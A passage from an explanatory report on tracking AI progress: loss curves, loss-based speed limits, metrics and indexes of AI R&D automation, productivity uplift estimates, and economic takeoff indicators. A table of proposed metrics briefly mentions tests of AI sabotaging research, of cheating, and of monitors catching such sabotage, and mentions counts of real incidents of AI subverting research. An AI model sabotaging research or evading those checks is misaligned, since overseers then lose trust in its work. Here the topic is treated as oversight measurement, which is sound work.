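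Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference between the two companies may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. OpenAI's slump may therefore explain why its acceleration was so large, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

Better training data is another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on each combination. Better data reduced the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, so the relative contributions may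 differ at large scale.

Patel and Han judged their models by benchmark results because loss on a fixed text would have been misleading. Training a model on data that closely resembles the test text lowers its loss without improving it as much at other things. If OpenAI began training on more code, its models' loss on the company's own code could fall faster than the models improved overall.

More computing power alone seems an unlikely explanation at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These included models that advanced the state of the art, which suggests that better methods or data accounted for much of the improvement. To separate the causes at OpenAI, analysts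 would need to know how much computing power was used for each model and how well old training methods work on new data.

### A speed limit based on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

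Pachocki expects the next important range of capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor in that range within five to six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier pace. How soon such a limit would matter therefore depends on whether the acceleration lasts, which is disputed.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. One objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards for good results. The figures for OpenAI's models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, show how much this omission can matter.

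| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 drove much of the acceleration in benchmark scores that began in 2024, and someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed it.

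In 2026 the opposite happened. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index began rising faster to match. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If the skill improved quickly before 2026 and more slowly afterwards, faster progress in pretraining could have offset the slowdown and kept the indexes on trend. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both mismatches.

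Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the figure by how they organize training or format the test. A company could stop pretraining just above the limit and continue much the same training under another name. Even without manipulation, figures from different companies cannot be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A common limit would therefore need a shared test text or a separate number for each company.

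Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's post also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. These are strong arguments against a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. They are weaker arguments against publishing loss, because a company has less reason to distort a figure that isn't used to restrict it.

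### What loss can contribute

Loss is most useful for following one company's pretraining over time, measured on the same text and with the same way of counting tokens. A company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and release. Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It can therefore give an earlier signal than public benchmarks if outsiders receive the figure promptly. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for the newest.

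Loss is a signal about pretraining, and the size of a fall in loss does not translate directly into capability. Lewis doubts that equal falls in loss mean equal gains in capability. He compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not rise or fall in step with it. A fall of 0.02 may bring little visible change at one level of loss and an important new ability at another. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

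A sudden change in the slope is therefore a good reason to ask a company what changed in its computing power, data and methods, and to test its newest models before release. If the capability index later rises faster too, the evidence for a general acceleration is much stronger. If only the index speeds up, as it did in 2024, reinforcement learning is the first explanation to check.

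## How much of AI research is done by AI, and how much faster does it go?

An observer needs figures from inside AI companies to tell how much of AI research is done by AI, because benchmark scores and pretraining loss only measure the results. Anthropic and OpenAI published many such figures in 2026. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes over 90% of the code, and each engineer contributes more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. But neither number shows that AI progress has even doubled in speed.

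### Share, uplift and acceleration

People often confuse three quantities. The share is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's speed or output. The acceleration factor measures the pace of AI progress.

Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks in a 40-hour week. Ninety of them are coding tasks, which together take 20 hours. AI then takes over all the coding and does it 8 times as fast. AI's share of the tasks is now 90%, but the week's work still takes 20 + 20/8 = 22.5 hours, so the uplift in speed is 40/22.5 = 1.78. Amdahl's law gives the general formula:

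uplift in speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the fraction of working time that the automated tasks used to take, and k is how many times faster those tasks have become. If coding used to take half of working time (s = 0.5), even instant coding could not raise the uplift above 2.

The effect on progress is smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives a rough formula in its April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this example, where AI does nine tenths of the tasks, the formula converts an uplift of 1.78 into progress that is about 1.25 times as fast.

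A small rise in the share can also bring a large increase in speed. If AI eliminates 90% of working time, research can go at most 10 times as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times, and at 100% this kind of limit disappears. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single human task, such as setting research direction, could hold back an otherwise automated process. Automating that task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share.

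### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of four kinds. The table includes their ratings of how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it would be to disclose.

| Kind | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experimental | AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
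| Experimental | How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behavior, such as sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
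| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Real incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
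| Organizational | How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organizational | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The sabotage tests, misalignment tests, defect records and incident counts concern only oversight. Most of the other metrics measure how much of AI research is done by AI. The most direct measure of pace is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, but better data or larger training runs can cause that fall as easily as automation can.

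Anthropic's June 2026 report has examples of the first two experimental metrics. The company tests how much each new Claude model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

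In the other example, two researchers and a group of Claude agents worked separately on the same AI safety problem, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Both tests show what AI can do once someone has defined success, but defining it is much of the work that people still do.

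The number of researchers is harder to interpret. A company that needs fewer researchers may cut staff, but researchers also become more valuable while they do the few things AI can't. Headcount could therefore rise until shortly before full automation.

### Time, computing power and money

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time by using AI to recognize the activity on their screens. A shift from writing and debugging code to directing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation in daily work. These records would also supply the value of s in the formula above, which analysts now have to guess. Tracking has to start early because nobody can reconstruct precisely how people spent their hours before they had AI tools.

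Someone would have to build the software, and staff may object to the surveillance. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and it could not distinguish an hour of exhausting review from an hour of routine typing. A change in company priorities can also change how people spend their time, even if AI does no more of the work.

Figures on computing power avoid the privacy problem. A company uses its chips for training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for its own staff. If internal inference grows sixfold in a year while customer use grows threefold, AI is probably doing more of the company's research, but if both triple, the company may simply have grown. Companies already track this use closely for budgeting, so the main extra work is sorting it into categories. Sorting rules differ between companies, and more efficient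 models do the same work with less computing power, so the figures can understate automation. They are also among the most sensitive indicators because they reveal a company's resources and strategy.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a partial answer. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The workday figure counts running time whether or not the agents succeed, so four agents that each run for eight hours count as four workdays even if three fail.

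The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power. It is easy to calculate from existing accounts and reveals less to competitors, but it is the most ambiguous of these measures. A company that spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it adds a $6 billion training run, the share rises to 87.5%, although AI does no more of the research than before. Higher chip prices would also raise the share. The capital share is most useful alongside the division of computing power, which shows whether the extra money went to training or to AI that works on research.

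### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure directly the share of AI research done by AI. Its scale comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by the tasks and skills they require, but its entries are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI wrote a finer list of more than sixty tasks, sorted them into six categories from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and gave each a rating from 0 to 5.

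Anthropic built a much larger list from its own records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 task nodes, 378 of which are the narrowest categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
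4. A separate Claude model judged the automation level, from AL0 to AL5.

The shares below are for August 2026.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Is occasionally handy, for example for lookups or brainstorming | |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | |
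| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Roughly 65% to 74% |
| AL4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| AL5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | None of the work measured |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. That is a very fast rise, but its size depends on where the boundaries between levels are set. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, one better model could have moved them all into AL4 at about the same time. The monthly shares for every level would show whether this happened. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads half of the task categories but those categories take up a tenth of the working hours, the share is 50% when counted by category and 10%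 when weighted by hours.

People can still have a lot to do at AL4. OpenAI found that over the preceding six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. When it sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures of activity.

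### When Claude rates Claude

Claude both does the work and rates how much of it Claude does. A separate model acting as the judge can catch some mistakes, but two versions of Claude may make the same ones. A judge that relies on documents will also tend to miss more of the human contribution, because AI agents leave complete logs while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may leave no record.

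A constant bias would distort the trend only a little. If the judge always overstated the share by a third, a rise from 15% to 30% would be measured as a rise from 20% to 40%, which is still a doubling. Changing the judge is a bigger problem, because a model that gives higher ratings could make automation appear to rise when it hadn't. Anthropic can guard against this by having each new judge rate the old tasks again. It could also ask the people who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

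Anthropic's June report included a related check for a different test. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't always side with AI, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge is. The automation index needs a comparison with human raters more than this test does, because it divides credit between people and Claude.

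### What eight times as much code means

Code is the easiest research output to count. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae, a news outlet, reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

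Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that the eightfold figure still implies a large uplift. His argument is compatible with the example at the start of the section, in which coding became 8 times faster and the uplift was only 1.78, because that example assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Someone who finishes 1.78 times as many projects then also writes 1.78 times as much code, and with coding at half the job, code per person could never more than double. At Anthropic it rose eightfold, so people must have chosen to do much more with code than before, and if they chose sensibly,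 the extra code was worth something.

Kwa's simplest model puts a value on it:

uplift in output = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This rests on several assumptions:

- Half of a researcher's time went to coding, which is roughly the median guess of people Kwa asked.
- A line of new code is as useful as a line of old code.
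- AI gives no help with anything except code.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The model also assumes a value for how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, and Kwa tested other values. If code is a poor substitute, the model implies that coding became about 23 times faster and now takes up only 17% of people's time, with an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, it implies that coding became about 5 times faster and takes up 83% of their time, with an uplift of 2.91. Time records from Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth, but the uplift would hardly change.

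That stability is partly a coincidence, because the degree of substitution barely affects the estimate when code increases by a factor close to e², or about 7.4. With a factor of 45, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if code is a poor substitute and 12.2 if it is a good one, so the estimate is much less certain.

The assumption about the value of each line is the most doubtful. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness. With that adjusted figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late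 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and code per person still rose to 8 times the baseline by mid-2026.

Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. A reader of Kwa's post raised a similar objection from experience with product development, saying that AI lets people test more ideas at lower cost, but they find good ones about as often as before. At Anthropic, people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

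Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The argument is reasonable for the second quarter if the range extends down to about 1.8, but it is much harder to apply to the third. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between those quarters, and no other indicator suggests that useful research output rose similarly. By the third quarter, the count was probably measuring mainly how easy code had become to produce.

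### What employees report

Surveys are easy to run and can cover work that produces no code. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

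When the result first appeared, in the Mythos Preview system card, Redwood Research objected that readers could not tell what "productivity uplift" meant or how carefully people had answered. The term can refer to at least three different comparisons:

- How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now?
- How many times as many employees would it need without AI?
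- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?

Redwood Research prefers to compare speed. Comparing numbers of employees gives a higher figure, because ten people can't simply do in one day what one person does in ten. A comparison based on last week's work can give a far higher one, because that work includes things nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, so the company did not save four years of labor it would have paid for.

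As a measure of speed, Redwood Research guessed that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone, and stressed its low confidence. It then converted uplift into progress in two steps. AI research depends on both labor and computing power for experiments, so it used this formula:

speedup of AI R&D = (uplift in speed)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power constant isolates the effect of AI tools and makes the second factor 1. A fourfold uplift then makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which I assume AI tools don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast. The same method gives the following figures for the other estimates.

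| Estimate | Uplift | Speedup of AI R&D | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Coding 8 times faster, same mix of work | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Kwa's simplest model, 8 times the code | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's poll, treated as speed | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

The exponents are guesses too. Redwood Research considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and a fourfold uplift would then make overall progress 1.34 or 2.09 times as fast, respectively. The uncertainty in converting uplift to overall progress is thus about as large as the disagreement over uplift.

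In the system card, Anthropic estimated that reaching its threshold of doubled progress through productivity gains would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough, which is within Cotra's range of four to nine. The estimate of 40 might be right if the poll captured general enthusiasm more than speed, but then the fourfold figure should not count as a measurement of speed.

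According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report still put the speedup of research below a factor of 2. Mowshowitz reported a factor of about 2 from METR's November assessment, but that figure includes gains from every cause, so we can't tell from it how much came from AI tools.

Repeating the same survey would make it more useful, but the answers would still be hard to compare over time, because people may overrate a new tool at first and later take it for granted. They may also stop counting an automated task as part of their job, so the uplift they report falls as automation rises. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who have thought hard about the definitions than a representative sample, and would like an outside group to run the same survey at several companies.

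### Why METR changed its trial

METR tested such impressions in a randomized trial. It gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took about 20% longer when developers used AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

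The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools are much better now. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still a reason to discount self-reports, although inexperience with AI explains part of it.

In August 2025, METR began a new trial with newer tools and more developers. Developers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) concluded in February that the data had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Participants also held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

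Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total time by 25%. But if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving. The more useful AI becomes, the more people will avoid working without it, so this bias grows with the effect the trial is meant to measure.

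METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three two-hour tasks at once, the trial could record six hours of work when only two have passed. METR believed AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

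METR is therefore changing the trial and looking at other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and it can cover agents that run at the same time. But transcripts don't show how long a person would have taken without AI, or whether anyone would have done the work at all, so analysts must estimate both. METR has also surveyed engineers and researchers, who reported an average uplift of around 2x.

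## What do investment, adoption and economic statistics reveal, and how late?

The figures in the previous section came from AI companies, which chose to publish them. Records of investment, adoption and economic output depend less on what companies choose to disclose, but they measure events further removed from the research. Companies order data centers before the models that will run in them exist, and customers adopt a model only after its release. National output may not change noticeably until years later.

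### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

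Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It measures how much companies expect to earn and is a rough guide to how much computing power they will have a year or two later. Not all of it goes to AI; Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

This spending could rise just as fast without a takeoff, for example if companies feared losing customers to a rival. However, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter in which the technology companies' spending and industry forecasts together imply that investors expect high economic growth, though with large uncertainty.

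Part of the increase comes from higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that prices for memory chips and other goods that data centers need had risen enough to raise headline inflation. If equipment cost 20% more than a year earlier, spending 80% more would buy only 50% more equipment.

Commitments are a much looser measure than spending. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle in late October 2026. That total includes energy contracts, some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. A 30-year, $30 billion lease adds the full $30 billion to a company's commitments when the company signs it, but only about $1 billion a year to its costs.

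Even money already spent may not have produced any computing power yet, because chips need a finished building and a power supply. Chip sales are a slightly closer measure of the computing power in use. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on November 17, 2026, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centers, according to Xinhua.

The price of renting a chip adds information because it depends on demand as well as supply. Todd expects it to rise toward the value of the work that AI can do on the chip. The price had been falling by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Companies would bid up the price like this if AI had begun to do much more valuable research. But a popular new coding product would have the same effect, and Anthropic had one at the time.

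### Revenue

Todd calls revenue the hardest "benchmark" to game, because customers have to pay for what they use. By his figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was on pace to grow 8-fold in a year.

The apparent acceleration in these growth rates could occur even if no company grew faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The invented figures below show total revenue when a large company grows 3.5-fold every year and a small one grows tenfold.

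| Year | Larger company ($ million) | Smaller company ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | |
| 2 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.1-fold |
| 3 | 12,250 | 10,000 | 22,250 | 4.9-fold |
| 4 | 42,875 | 100,000 | 142,875 | 6.4-fold |

The total's growth speeds up because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of it. A monitoring rule based on revenue should therefore track each company's growth separately, and it should also avoid annualizing short periods. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized growth in the first three months of 2026 at 81-fold, which means its revenue roughly tripled in one quarter (3⁴ = 81). He doubts this could last, because there is not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

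A more basic flaw of revenue as a sign of takeoff is that it leaves out the AI a company uses for its own research. A company that moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to internal research could lose revenue just as its research sped up.

### Surveys and usage data

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* collects several of them. Gallup and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming both found that the share of American workers who use generative AI for work was still rising toward 50%, while a team led by Hartley found that it had fallen.

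Business surveys have the same difficulty. The US Census Bureau originally asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and later broadened the question to any business function. A furniture maker whose accountant uses a chatbot would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the measured adoption rate would rise even if no firm changed its behavior.

The measured adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with 100 employees in total do not, the adoption rate is 10% of firms but up to 90% of workers.

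The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use AI. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption by firms and consumers was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Their evidence on open models, which anyone can download and run, shows how far surveys and usage data can diverge. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI chose open models, and the share was similar among businesses covered by the payments company Ramp. But open models were quickly gaining market share on low-cost services that route requests to many models. Those services attract heavy and sophisticated users, who may be adopting open models earlier than everyone else or may just have unusual needs.

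Some of AI's value never appears as revenue, because many people use it free or would pay more than they do. Economists call this value consumer surplus, and they can estimate it by asking how much people would have to be paid to give up a product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts this surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026, an increase of 58%.

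None of these measures closely tracks the pace of AI research. If every AI company stopped work on new models, adoption would probably keep rising for years as businesses learned to use the existing ones. Conversely, a few thousand researchers could hand most of their work to AI without changing the results of a national survey. Adoption data are more useful for judging how soon better models will affect jobs and output.

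### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist Nordhaus asked whether computing and AI would push economic growth past a point after which it kept accelerating, an economic version of takeoff. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year.

Fast progress in computing does not guarantee this, because people also need food, energy and other physical goods. In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace everything else. If it is a good substitute, spending shifts toward the fast-improving part of the economy and overall growth rises, perhaps very quickly. If it is a poor substitute, most spending ends up going to the slow-improving parts, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to overall growth.

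The version published in 2021 has six tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of them in a monthly set of indicators, launched as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the choice of tests.

| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labor | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
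| Productivity growth is rising | Yes | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | |
| Capital is rising relative to output, perhaps ever faster | No | The ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts is rising | No | No regular estimates exist yet |

For the fourth test, Nordhaus expected quality-adjusted capital to grow faster than output in a takeoff, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. The Lab agrees that some kinds of capital might accumulate early on, but expects each unit of capital to produce more and more once machines drive growth, which would lower the ratio. Because the ratio could rise or fall in a takeoff, it is not much use in a monitoring rule.

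In 2015, only two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, those for capital's share of income and for information capital. He extended both trends into the future. At its recent pace, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and in his model growth starts to accelerate at that level. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the 2021 version, summarizes that version's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

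### How the Takeoff Tracker works

Five of the tracker's 12 indicators are used for the three tests from Nordhaus. They are total factor productivity growth, the capital share of income and three measures of information capital. The Lab added the other seven, two of which measure the network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier. If it reached 100% for electronics, machines could in effect make more machines without human labor.

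The table shows the ratings from July 1, 2026.

| Indicator | Rating | What the Lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| 10-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
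| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any sector | Neutral | Below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
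| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Total factor productivity is output growth that more labor or capital cannot explain, so economists use it as a rough measure of efficiency.

In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators strong, four mild and six neutral. The only change from June was in real interest rates, which it raised from neutral to mild while still describing them as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". In both months it saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

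The Lab rates each indicator by comparing recent data with simulations of a world in which nothing unusual happens. For shares, it first converts a share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The Lab fits a straight trend line to the data from the start of the series, typically 1997, through 2019. The model allows for good and bad years to come in runs, because each deviation from the line depends partly on recent deviations.
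2. It uses this model to simulate an artificial history and fits the model again to that history. Many repetitions show how uncertain the original trend was.
3. From each refitted model, it simulates values for the years after 2019. The simulated values vary around the trend line's level in 2010, so the trend stays flat from that year on.
4. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average of the simulated data.

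A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. Values between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral, and those at or below the 20th are contradictory.

The one-year average reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If annual growth jumped from 2% to 6% and stayed there, the average would be only 3% after three months and 4% after six. The time it takes to publish the data adds to this delay.

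### An old trend can count as new evidence

The choice of 2010 in the third step has a large effect on the results. An indicator that has risen by exactly one point a year since 1997 and stood at 50 in 2010 would reach 60 in 2020 and 66 in 2026. If the simulations vary around 50 and exceed 55 only 5% of the time, the tracker would rate this indicator as strong evidence in 2026, and would have done so in 2020 too, two years before the release of ChatGPT. But the pace never changed, so the acceleration factor is 1. If the simulations had followed the old trend upward instead, the 2026 value would be in the middle of them and the rating would be neutral.

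An indicator that has been falling can reverse sharply and still take years to reach a high level. Suppose it stood at 50 in 2010, fell one point a year to 41 in 2019, and then rose two points a year. It would not reach 55 until 2026. Productivity growth may be such an indicator, since Nordhaus found that it was slowing.

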